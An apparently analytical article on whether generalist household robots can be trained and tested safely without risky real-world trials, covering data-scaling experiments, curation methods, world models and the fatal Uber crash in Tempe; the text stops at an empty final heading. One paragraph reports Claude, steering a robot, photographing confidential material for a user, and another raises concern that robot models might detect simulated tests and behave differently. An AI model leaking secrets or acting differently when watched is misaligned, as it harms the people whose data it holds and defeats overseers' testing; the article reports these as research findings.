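# Safe Training Data for Robots: Can Counterfactual Prediction Replace Risky Real-World Trials?

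## Why safe robots seem to need unsafe data

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or car. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists parcel delivery, security patrols and care for the elderly among its current uses. Engineers once wrote the control rules by hand, but the leading systems now learn how to behave from recorded experience, so the choice of experience affects safety. A robot meant to work anywhere has to learn from many kinds of situation, including dangerous ones. But a robot that hasn't learned enough can hurt people and break things while it gathers that experience. Researchers have proposed several solutions. The most ambitious is to have a computer predict what an untried action would lead to, so that nobody has to try it.

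A household robot told to tidy up after dinner in a kitchen it has never seen has to find the dishwasher, pick up glasses without crushing them and work around a toddler. Some possible failures are mechanical, such as dropping a pan, but many depend on what the objects are and what people do with them. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, imagine a robot that leaves plastic on a stove, hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or answers a request to clean the kitchen by mixing bleach with ammonia.

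The example is only slightly ahead of what robots can do now. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built its π0.5 model to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that a successor follows instructions in unfamiliar places, handles various kitchen appliances and can operate an espresso machine.

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses, and its instruction, into actions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as *p*(actions | observation, instruction), the probability of each possible next stretch of movement given, for example, the current camera image, the joint positions and the words "clear the table". A policy for a single task can be small and precise. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a generalist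 policy, also called a general decision model, as one model that has to handle many tasks, places and objects, usually from images and plain-language instructions. The kitchen robot needs a generalist policy because no manufacturer can train a separate one for every home.

A rollout is one sequence of actions and outcomes, which may be real, simulated or predicted. A real-world trial is a run of a policy on a physical machine, for training or testing. Within a rollout, each action changes what the robot sees next. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, a glass tips, and the policy must then respond to a tipping glass, which may not appear in even a thousand error-free demonstrations. How well it responds depends heavily on coverage, the extent to which the data contain the situations the policy will meet and the actions it will choose.

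Two kinds of program can produce rollouts without a robot. A physics simulator computes outcomes from hand-written physical laws and object models. It works with quantities such as the positions, velocities, contacts, masses and friction coefficients listed in the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026). A world model instead learns from data to predict what the robot will observe after given actions. Hou and colleagues write it as *p*(future states | current state, actions, instruction), so it takes as input the actions that a policy outputs. They count a program that generates plausible video as a world model only if its predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that helps the robot decide. For example, a video in which a glass survives every grip doesn't help a robot choose how hard to squeeze.

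### Constraints, training and testing

The circle appears at three points in a robot's development, and the remedies differ.

Setting safety constraints is a circular problem that arises before any data exist. To collect data safely in a new kitchen, engineers have to set limits, such as a maximum force, a distance from people, and surfaces that the robot may not touch. But they learn which limits they need partly by watching what the robot does. For example, they might rule out collisions and then see the robot set a plastic bowl on a warm hob. After they add a rule about hobs, the robot does something else they didn't foresee. Tight limits can also stop the robot from doing the task.

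Safety was easier to specify for older robots because engineers could define the danger in advance as a set of unsafe physical states that the robot and its surroundings had to avoid. Sinha and colleagues credit that compact definition with decades of progress on mathematical guarantees. A household robot cannot simply treat contact as the danger, since most household work involves contact. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for the safety of physical AI, contrast this with self-driving cars, whose safety centres on avoiding collisions. Sinha and colleagues also consider it infeasible to list every rule about what objects mean. Alt and colleagues describe safe behaviour in a kitchen with a child in it as an open problem, because any specification may have gaps that nobody can list beforehand.

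One workaround is to furnish the practice kitchen with unbreakable things, or to budget for replacing whatever the robot breaks. This solves the problem of broken dishes but doesn't protect a toddler, and a robot that practices in a kitchen without hazards gets no experience of them.

Sinha and colleagues argue that volume alone is not enough and that coverage matters more, so training data should include failures and rare or dangerous events as well as successes. Most groups, however, collect and release expert demonstrations that ended well. A policy trained on those has seen many good grasps but no examples of what to do after a glass slips. Sinha and colleagues write that collecting the missing examples may require putting people and robots in harm's way. This claim is tentative. Their position paper reports no experiment on how many dangerous examples a policy needs, and they call the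 safety implications of the trade-off largely underexplored.

In a related argument, Alt and colleagues conclude that safety training needs many rare cases, more than a handful of staged accidents could supply. The same instruction can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another, and models that recognise a risk in the abstract have failed to act on it in a concrete case.

The difficulty returns when developers refine a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Physical rollouts at this stage are expensive and dangerous, Sinha and colleagues write, and they seldom contain the rare events that may matter most. The rarer an event is, the more times a robot is likely to fail before encountering it. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from a new nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, puts typical published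 success rates for current robot models at around 80 to 90 per cent in controlled benchmarks. If a hazard turned up once in 10,000 rollouts, a robot with that success rate would fail 1,000 to 2,000 times, on average, for every encounter with the hazard. In many of those failures the arm would simply freeze, but others could break a dish or strike a person.

Even if developers solved training, the circular problem would remain in testing, because somebody still has to establish that the finished policy is safe. It is hard to dispute that testers may not stage some of the situations that matter most, such as a child reaching for a hot pan in the robot's grip. Alt and colleagues make the ethical objection explicitly. Sinha and colleagues call establishing safety through real-world tests "unsafe by definition", which is too strong if taken literally. A robot can show that it stops for a mannequin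 without endangering anybody, and Sinha and colleagues themselves accept statistically careful hardware trials as evidence.

So testers turn to written questions, simulators and world models. To check whether these substitutes can be trusted, they would like to compare the results with real outcomes in the same dangerous situations, which they lack. Sinha and colleagues propose combining many imperfect offline tests with a limited number of real ones, which reduces the exposure to danger but doesn't remove it. Alt and colleagues also worry that capable robot models will detect when a kitchen looks simulated and behave differently there. They extrapolate this from language models that can detect when they are being tested, and they cite no case of a robot doing so.

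### Why language models had an easier start

Developers of language models also wanted systems that could handle almost anything, but they did not face the training circle in this form. They started with text in which people had already recorded accidents, bad advice and warnings. A model can learn about kitchen fires from such accounts without anyone starting one. In later training by trial and error, a bad answer can go no further than a scoring program or a human rater, and the next attempt starts afresh.

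Robotics has no archive of comparable size that pairs what a machine sensed with the motor commands it issued and what followed. Perlo and colleagues describe data acquisition as a traditional bottleneck for embodied AI that shared datasets and transfer from other kinds of data have begun to ease. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that each new attempt takes time, equipment, energy and people to supervise the robot and reset the scene. They add that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a position where it cannot continue its original plan. A robot trial is therefore harder to restart than a conversation with a language model.

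Many generalist robot policies build on models that learned from web images and language, so a robot can inherit some knowledge from text, but it does not reliably inherit good conduct. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, steered a robot. At a user's request, Claude photographed confidential material and gave the user the photo, although the same model refuses to give out a user's secrets in text. One demonstration cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that safety training in text may not carry over to a robot.

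The two fields differ in degree, since a language model that manages someone's email or operates other software also acts on the world, and its trials can do damage.

### The training circle as an argument

The training circle has the most proposed ways out, and it is easiest to examine as three premises:

1. A generalist policy needs varied examples, including examples of dangerous situations.
2. Only real-world trials can supply them.
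3. Real-world trials with a policy that is not ready are dangerous.

If all of these premises hold, nobody can make a generalist policy safe without first doing something unsafe. Each way to avoid this conclusion rejects one of the premises, though usually only in part. A method that eliminated nine-tenths of the dangerous trials would not refute the argument, but it would still protect many people from harm.

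Data curation is meant to reduce the number of examples a robot needs. It means choosing, weighting, relabelling or adding to training data instead of only collecting more. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it more narrowly, for robots that learn by imitation, as the problem of finding which expert demonstrations contribute most to the policy's expected return, meaning its average score on the task. Its method, CUPID, estimates how each demonstration affects the resulting policy's performance. If a few well-chosen examples can replace many, a robot needs to spend less time among people while it is still untrained.

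Curation can also extract more from failures that have already happened. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the training method for π0.7 lets developers keep failed or slow attempts they might otherwise have thrown away, labeled as such. But no method of selection can find a grease fire in data that contain none, so somebody still has to add that example and decide where to get it.

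Simulation and learned prediction could supply examples without real-world trials. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes robots whose policies train largely on imagined rollouts instead of repeated physical trials. The kitchen robot could drop the same glass a thousand times inside a world model. Sinha and colleagues see potential in using world models for failures too hazardous to provoke on purpose, but they note that generative world models struggle to predict what they have not seen. A world model with no grease fires in its training data may need some before it can replace real trials, in which case the need for unsafe data has only moved from the policy to the world model.

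A physics simulator is less exposed to this problem because its equations apply to combinations of objects and movements that nobody has recorded. But someone must supply the masses, the friction and the behaviour of the materials. Mistakes there contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real machine, which Perlo and colleagues count among the sources of accidental harm. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) supports the premise, arguing that real-world data "remains indispensable" because simulators cannot yet faithfully reproduce physical contact, with its sensor noise, imperfect hardware and unexpected touches. That judgement applies to the simulators of 2025, and better ones could overturn it.

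Text and video from the web are another source of data that requires no robot trials. A video of someone scalding a hand shows the hazard, but it contains no motor commands, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. Sinha and colleagues list this mismatch among the risks of using such data directly.

Loosely, a counterfactual prediction is any forecast of what an untried action would lead to. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) both require something stricter. The prediction must take one recorded episode, such as the glass that slipped last night, and say what would have happened in it had the robot acted otherwise. Zhang and colleagues have in mind an investigator examining a vehicle's log after an incident, who needs an answer about that particular drive rather than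 a plausible story about another.

Precautions deny that trials with an unready policy have to be dangerous. In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026)

 being the paper that introduced the technique, a person steers the robot by remote control as usual. A second learned policy, which keeps training as the data grow, disturbs the person's commands in the way that a policy trained on the current data would be likely to go wrong. The person corrects each disturbance as it comes, so the data fill up with recoveries from the robot's probable mistakes. The paper rests its claim of safety on the human's constant control, and that holds only where a person can correct a mistake before it does harm.

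A robot that uses a related approach is already on sale. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes NEO, a $20,000 household robot from 1X Technologies. NEO handles only the most basic tasks alone, and a 1X employee operates it remotely for the rest. The company hopes that data from consenting customers' homes will eventually make it autonomous.

Fixed precautions lead back to the constraint circle because a force limit protects only against the dangers its designers had in mind. A robot can stay within every force limit while gently setting a plastic bowl on a warm hob, where the bowl could melt.

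## Experiments on how varied and how well chosen robot data must be

The training circle starts from the premise that a generalist policy needs varied examples, including examples of danger. Researchers can test the need for variety fairly directly by training many versions of a policy on data sets that differ in one respect, running each version in unfamiliar places and comparing the results. The need for dangerous examples is harder to test without staging the dangers.

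### More places or more repetitions

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran an early and unusually large test of this kind, with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 rollouts on a real robot arm. Each policy learned a single task by imitation, copying the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. In the pouring task, the robot picked up a bottle, tilted it over a mug and set it down on a coaster. In the mouse task, it picked up a computer mouse and placed it on a pad, facing forward.

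The numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations usually increase together, so the team varied them separately. To study the effect of environments, they kept the objects the same and recorded 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 environments. After discarding bad recordings, they trained 21 policies per task. Each policy learned from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, using all of the demonstrations from each environment, half of them, a quarter, and so on.

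Each policy then made 40 attempts across eight new environments. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task, without knowing which policy they were watching. The team divided each policy's total by the maximum possible, so a flawless policy scores 1. They ran similar experiments with 32 objects in one environment, and with 32 environments that each had its own object.

The published scores show how doubling the data affects performance. A team with about 50 demonstrations from each of eight places could double its data by collecting more in the same places or by visiting eight new ones.

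| Training data | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 places, about 50 demonstrations in each | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 8 places, about 100 demonstrations in each | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 16 places, about 50 demonstrations in each | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Going back to the same places did not measurably improve pouring (the drop from 0.73 to 0.69 is probably noise) and helped a little with the mouse. Going to eight new places closed about half the gap to a perfect score for pouring and about two-fifths for the mouse. The pattern also holds at the smallest scale, where a pouring policy trained on about 107 demonstrations scored 0.14 when they all came from one place and 0.32 when they were split between two.

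Collecting more demonstrations in each place still helps when there are only a few. The pouring policy scored 0.39 when trained on about three demonstrations from each of 32 places, and 0.73 with twice as many demonstrations. Lin and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 50 per place, though they suggest that more dexterous tasks may need more. The policies handled new objects better than new places. Training on eight objects was enough for a score of about 0.8 on unfamiliar ones, as long as the robot stayed in the same environment.

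The team describes the benefit of variety as a power law. Write *S* for the score and *N* for the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two. Then

1 − *S* ≈ *β* · *N*^(−*a*)

where 1 − *S* is the shortfall, and *β* and *a* are constants that depend on the task. Under a power law, every doubling of *N* removes the same fraction of the shortfall. Fitting the published mouse scores, with places and objects varied together, gives 1 − *S* ≈ 1.26 · *N*^(−0.68), so each doubling removes about 38 per cent. By the same relation, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, which matches the forecast that Lin and colleagues published and left for future work to check. The number of demonstrations followed no clear power law when the places and objects stayed fixed.

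The forecast of 1,191 is uncertain because it extends a line through six points, the largest at 32 pairs. Six points are also too few to show whether some shortfall would remain however many places the robot had seen.

The policies trained on 32 pairs fully completed the task in 85 per cent of pouring trials and 92.5 per cent of mouse trials, in new places with new objects. The team then added two tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs, and the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5 and 90 per cent of trials. Success rates in some places were well below these averages. Pouring worked in every trial in four of the eight test environments, but in only two of five trials in another.

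### Variety for generalist policies

Results for single tasks don't show how much variety a policy needs when it must do many tasks. Physical Intelligence studied this with π0.5, its home-cleaning model. *π0.5* (2025) reports that performance generally rose as the company added training locations, up to 104. The model trained on all 104 locations had never seen the test homes, but it did about as well there as a comparison model trained on data from those homes. For these chores, at least, data from other homes could replace data from the home where the robot had to work.

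But robot data from 104 locations were not enough on their own. Only about 400 hours of the full model's training data came from mobile robots like the one in the tests. The model also learned from stationary arms in many environments, various robots in laboratories, captioned web images and language labels. When the company left out all of these other sources, performance fell sharply, even for a version that had trained in the test homes. Leaving out either the stationary arms or the laboratory robots also reduced performance. Web data made no significant difference to the chores, but it helped the robot pick up kinds of objects missing from its own data.

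*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a test with far more data. The company first trained its policy on recordings people had made with handheld grippers, then on data that came mostly from robots. It tested the policy in unfamiliar environments on four chores: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robot succeeded in 26 per cent of trials without the handheld recordings, 53 per cent with about 2,500 hours of them, and 75 per cent with 20,000 hours.

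The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, cut the failure rate from 31 to 25 per cent, or by about a fifth. If each further doubling also cut failures by a fifth, reaching one failure in a hundred would take about 15 more doublings, or roughly 650 million hours in total. That projection is crude, since larger models and better methods would also help, but it suggests that adding hours alone is a slow way to make a household robot reliable. Xiaomi varied the number of hours but not the places, so its figures can't show how much of the gain came from variety. The company also tested its own product.

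*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found a similar trend with recordings from real robots. Success rates rose consistently as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. VLA (vision-language-action) is a common design for generalist policies.

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports that simply pooling data sets from different robots often made performance worse. The operators didn't know which model they were testing, and the study separated running the robot from judging the outcome, so biased scoring is an unlikely explanation. Whether pooling helps depends heavily on how the data represent an action, which may explain the apparent conflict with the π0.5 results. "Rotate the third joint by ten degrees" means different things on two different arms, while "move the gripper five centimetres forward from its current position" means much the same on both.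 The study found that describing actions relative to the gripper was critical for transfer between robots, and Xiaomi also described them this way.

More varied data also doesn't improve every skill. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that most scaling research has aimed at breadth, and that a policy can cope with many new scenes while its physical precision stays limited by the manipulation data. For example, a robot trained on glasses in a hundred kitchens may recognise any glass but still squeeze it with the wrong force.

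### Selecting demonstrations

Collecting data in eight new places may be more useful than collecting another round in the old ones, but collectors often have an incentive to do the opposite. Sinha and colleagues warn that collectors may maximise volume at the expense of quality, and repeat demonstrations in a familiar room are probably the easiest kind to produce. They also consider it an open question whether to prune, modify or add to a data set at all, and how best to do so.

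CUPID, the method for ranking expert demonstrations, uses influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. This avoids having to remove each demonstration in turn and retrain the policy every time, which would take far too long. The developer first runs the policy and records which rollouts succeed. CUPID then estimates, for each demonstration, whether giving it more weight would make the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely. The developer can then drop the demonstrations that score badly or add promising ones from a reserve.

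This kind of selection learns from rollouts, so it needs some real trials first and can't replace them all. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Graphs* that such methods identify which existing demonstrations to discard, but not what to record next.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software in which AI agents review each rollout, decide whether it belongs in the training set and record the reasons. In one experiment with eight tasks, the agents and a team of experts each chose 60 demonstrations per task from the same set of 100 rollouts. Policies trained on the agents' choices succeeded in 92.7 per cent of real-robot trials, and those trained on the experts' choices in 93.1 per cent. The agents also reduced the time people spent per session, excluding physical collection, from about 90 minutes to 14.

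That result shows that software can sort rollouts in place of experts. It doesn't show that sorting improved the policies, because the experiment included no policy trained on 60 randomly chosen rollouts or on all 100. The scores from Lin and colleagues provide an uncurated baseline for one simple rule, spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more places. Going from one place to two more than doubled the pouring score.

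### Using failures to decide what to record

A policy that learns by imitation can't train on failures the same way it trains on successes, because it would learn to copy the mistakes. The developer has to label the failures, add a recovery to them, or use them to decide which successful demonstrations are missing.

*RoboLineage* tested whether failures can guide the collection of new demonstrations for two tasks, stacking cubes and opening a drawer. The initial policies succeeded in about a quarter of trials. Over three rounds, each method added 90 successful demonstrations, and the methods differed only in how they chose them. Random collection raised success to 36.7 per cent in stacking and 37.8 per cent with the drawer. Collection guided by the software's analysis of failures raised it to 83.3 and 78.9 per cent, slightly below what human experts achieved. These figures average three independent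 runs with 60 final trials in each.

In the stacking task, the software first recommended grasps from unfamiliar positions, then, as the policy improved, better centring of the cube before release, and finally better timing of the release. A much simpler method that counted which phase of the task had failed most often reached 66.7 per cent in stacking. Much of the benefit therefore came from paying attention to failures, and less from sophisticated analysis.

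Bauer and colleagues found a more mixed effect. Their software groups similar segments from many rollouts into behaviours, such as reaching for a bowl, and graphs which behaviours tend to follow one another and which end in failure. To test how much good advice would help, they retrained policies for three tasks with 30 extra demonstrations, trying several choices of demonstrations for each task.

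In a table-setting task, the original data lacked scenes with a milk carton on the left of the shelf, and only extra demonstrations of that position improved the policy. In a tray-preparation task, demonstrations with a bowl on the bottom shelf helped. In a long cooking task, no choice of 30 demonstrations made a significant difference.

The authors conclude that targeted data help only when they address the most frequent failure. The cooking result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a long task can fail at many points, so fixing one leaves many others, and 30 demonstrations may have been too few. Eighteen people then used either the graphs or ordinary videos to choose what data to collect. They reported less effort with the graphs, but their choices were about equally good with both.

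### Relabelling and recombining recorded episodes

Developers can also get new training examples from an old recording by rewriting its instruction. For example, if a robot told to put a cup on the shelf puts it in the sink instead, a person or a language model can change the instruction to "put the cup in the sink". The recorded movements are then a correct demonstration of the new instruction.

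*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes the automatic labelling of more than 100,000 hours of recordings. Xiaomi cut the recordings into short segments of equal length, and a vision-language model described what changed in each. The policy then learned which movements lead from one scene to another. The work took about two weeks. Every handheld recording in the company's scaling experiment had these labels, so the rise from 26 to 75 per cent reflects both the labels and the recordings.

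Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* isolates the value of labels more cleanly by comparing versions of the model that worked the same way when running but differed in whether their training had included labels for subtasks, such as "pick up the pillow" as part of "clean the bedroom". The version with labels came second among all those tested, while the version without them did significantly worse. Removing people's verbal instructions, which made up about 11 per cent of the relevant examples, also markedly reduced performance.

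Developers could create some safety examples without any danger by labeling recordings. For example, they could take a recording of a robot standing beside bottles of bleach and ammonia, add an instruction to mix them, and label staying still as the correct response. This would give the policy an example of refusing, but would not teach it what to do after someone had mixed the chemicals.

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the recorded scene. A developer might edit the images to turn a blue plastic cup red and keep the original motor commands, because a cup's colour rarely affects how it responds to a grip. If the edit instead turns the cup into a thin wine glass, the same grip might crush it, yet the altered example would still record a success. The developer therefore has to know which features affect the outcome, which is often what the robot still needs to learn about unfamiliar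 dangers.

Splicing episodes carries a similar risk. A developer might join the approach from one recording to the grasp from another, which makes sense only if the robot and the object are in nearly the same state at the join. Even then, proofs about coverage show that there are limits to what recombined data can establish about actions nobody tried.

### Recording without a robot

People usually record robot demonstrations by remote control, or teleoperation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that the data closely match the robot's actual abilities. But teleoperation needs a robot and an operator for every hour of recording, the controls are clumsy, and as he understands it only a fraction of the data proves useful. Operators also have accidents when they forget they are controlling a robot and move in a way it can't handle.

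A handheld gripper lets people collect data without a robot, so no half-trained machine moves near anyone during recording. A person does the task by hand, using a tool with two fingers and a camera. Software reconstructs the tool's path from the camera images, and a robot arm with a similar gripper can later follow the same kind of path.

Lin and colleagues trained policies entirely on handheld recordings, and these policies controlled a real arm with around 90 per cent success in new places. For ordinary tabletop tasks, this is direct evidence against the premise that only real-world trials can supply the examples a policy needs. However, about a tenth of the recordings were unusable. The software loses track of the tool in dark rooms or near blank walls. Large moving objects such as doors can also disrupt its tracking, so the team avoided tasks like opening drawers.

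Ordinary video of people is even cheaper, but developers have to infer the hand's movements and convert them into movements a robot can make. They can also use video to train a model of how scenes change, as was done for the world model DreamDojo.

### Levine's objection

Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay "Sporks of AGI" that simulation, human video and handheld grippers can't replace real robot experience. He compares them to a spork, which replaces a spoon and a fork but does neither job well. Levine has a commercial interest in the question because his company trains its models on large amounts of robot data, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

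Levine argues that substitute data help when they show behaviour that the robot can also perform and the model treats the substitute scene and the real one as alike. A more capable model is better at telling the two apart, so substitute data help it less. Developers can try to hide the differences, for example by disguising a human hand as a gripper, but this also removes information that the model could have used. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real robot data but shouldn't replace them.

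One reader of the essay replied that this is close to a tautology, because training on the real task is obviously best. The useful question is how much of that training a robot needs. The reader pointed out that tennis players build most of their skill in drills and then adapt it in matches against strong opponents. Another reader argued that for robots with dexterous hands, data from human hands may be a closer match than data from robots with simple grippers.

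The experiments give this reply some support. The arm used by Lin and colleagues needed no robot demonstrations. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, models of three sizes trained on the same 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, and success rose with size from 61 to 75 to 79 per cent. If more capable models got much less out of substitute data, one might expect size to help less than it did. But Xiaomi also gave every model further training, for which it had collected more than 7,200 hours of data on its own robots. Its results therefore fit Levine's view that substitutes are a supplement.

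Xiaomi varied the handheld hours and kept the later robot training the same. For safety, it would be more informative to hold the handheld data constant, reduce the robot hours step by step, and measure when the policy begins to fail and how badly.

Levine's objection is strongest for problems caused by the robot's own body. A handheld gripper has no elbow to hit a shelf, no joint limits to reach and no delay between command and movement. A skilled person holding the tool also won't make the mistakes of a half-trained policy. Handheld recordings can therefore teach a robot a great deal about kitchens but leave out many of the ways the robot could hurt someone.

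### Success rates and harm

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether the robot finished its task, and their results reflect harm only incidentally. Under Lin and colleagues' scoring rules for pouring, a robot that knocks over the mug while putting down the bottle gets one point out of three for that step, the same as one that puts the bottle down beside the coaster. In the charger task, a trial can count as a success even if the robot hits the power strip. The testers also sensibly kept the bottles capped, so no robot could spill anything. The agents in *RoboLineage* do note safety issues when they evaluate a policy, but the comparisons between methods use success rates.

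The experiments also have too few trials to detect rare harm reliably. A robot that hurt somebody once in every 100 tasks on average would have a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 trials without an incident. Sixty trials are enough to distinguish a success rate of 37 per cent from one of 83 per cent, but 60 trials without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of nearly 5 per cent.

Choosing data by their effect on success can also lead a team to neglect dangerous failures. Suppose a policy drops objects in one run out of five and leaves plastic on a hot hob in one run out of a thousand. Eliminating the second fault would raise the success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a team pursuing success would spend its budget on dropped objects. To keep the graph readable, the software from Bauer and colleagues by default hides branches that fewer than 2 per cent of rollouts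 follow, which would include the plastic on the hob. A team could rank failures by severity instead of frequency, but only those that somebody has already seen.

Collecting data in more places would capture some hazards by chance, such as a hob switched on or a knife near the edge of the counter. But the usual recording practice excludes moving hazards. Lin and colleagues advise collectors to keep other moving things out of the camera's view, because they can disrupt the software that tracks the gripper. Under that rule, the recordings would not show a child moving nearby, however many kitchens were added.

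## Real-world trials: reports of harm and tests of precautions

Success rates are a poor measure of harm, so evidence that trials with an unready policy are dangerous has to come from accidents and from experiments that try to make trials safer. The most thoroughly investigated accident involved a car.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with a driving system still in development. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from sensor logs and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

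The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in less than half that distance, even within the software's braking limits.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
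| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

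Uber added the one-second delay as a precaution because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software paused to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the software planned a gentle slowdown instead. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

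Uber was relying mainly on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

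Uber had removed or neglected other safeguards. It had cut the crew from two operators to one. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars used the same frequencies. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage, even though they had caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them.

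The NTSB calls the operator's lapse a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The same problem could affect anyone who supervises a household robot. Someone watching a robot that makes a mistake once a week has less reason to stay alert than someone watching a clumsy one, and gets very little practice at stepping in.

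Uber's system was not a generalist policy, and engineers had written some of the rules that failed. More driving data alone would not have corrected the decision to discard tracking history. The hazard was not unusual either. A one-day count that June recorded 66 pedestrians on a stretch of about 500 feet with no sidewalks, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The designers could have planned for people crossing there without waiting for an accident.

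### Predicting a different outcome

After the crash, Volvo and Uber each estimated what would have happened with different software. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in 20 scenarios that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

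These estimates are close to counterfactual prediction in the strict sense, since they start from one recorded episode and change what the car did. They put nobody at risk and suggest which safeguard to restore. But Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and nobody can repeat that night's events to check the estimates. Both companies also had a reason to want a favourable answer.

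Volvo's simulation created 20 scenarios from one fatal crash, but it relied on recordings of that crash for the car's speed and Herzberg's approximate movements. Engineers could have simulated a similar crossing beforehand, but they would have had to guess how their own software would misidentify the pedestrian. Without real sensor data from someone pushing a bicycle at night, it would have been hard to predict that the software would repeatedly reclassify her. Engineers could have collected that data on a closed test track.

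### Robot incidents in 2025 and 2026

Records of robot incidents are much thinner. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, reports that a Chinese robot training for a competition slammed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. The only damage described is to the robot.

Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes harm to a person at a show rather than in a trial. Engineers said the robot was functioning as intended. If so, it would have passed a test of whether it could perform its routine, because the danger came from where the child was standing.

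Two lawsuits contain more detail, though the accounts don't report that a court has established any of it. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges that the company dismissed him after he warned executives about its robots. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel claims that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI calls the allegations false and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Gruendel filed the suit on 21 November 2025, according to DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025).

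The other plaintiff, Peter Hinterdobler, is a robotics technician who alleges that an industrial arm knocked him out while he and an engineer were taking it apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. He is suing Tesla and the arm's manufacturer, FANUC, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025). The alleged injury happened in July 2023, according to Today's General Counsel's *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (2025). His account is about taking apart a factory machine, so even if a court accepts it, it is not evidence about learned policies.

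These four cases show that robots can be strong enough to hurt people and can move in ways bystanders don't expect, which few engineers would dispute, but they don't show that trials of unready policies often cause injuries.

### The missing denominator

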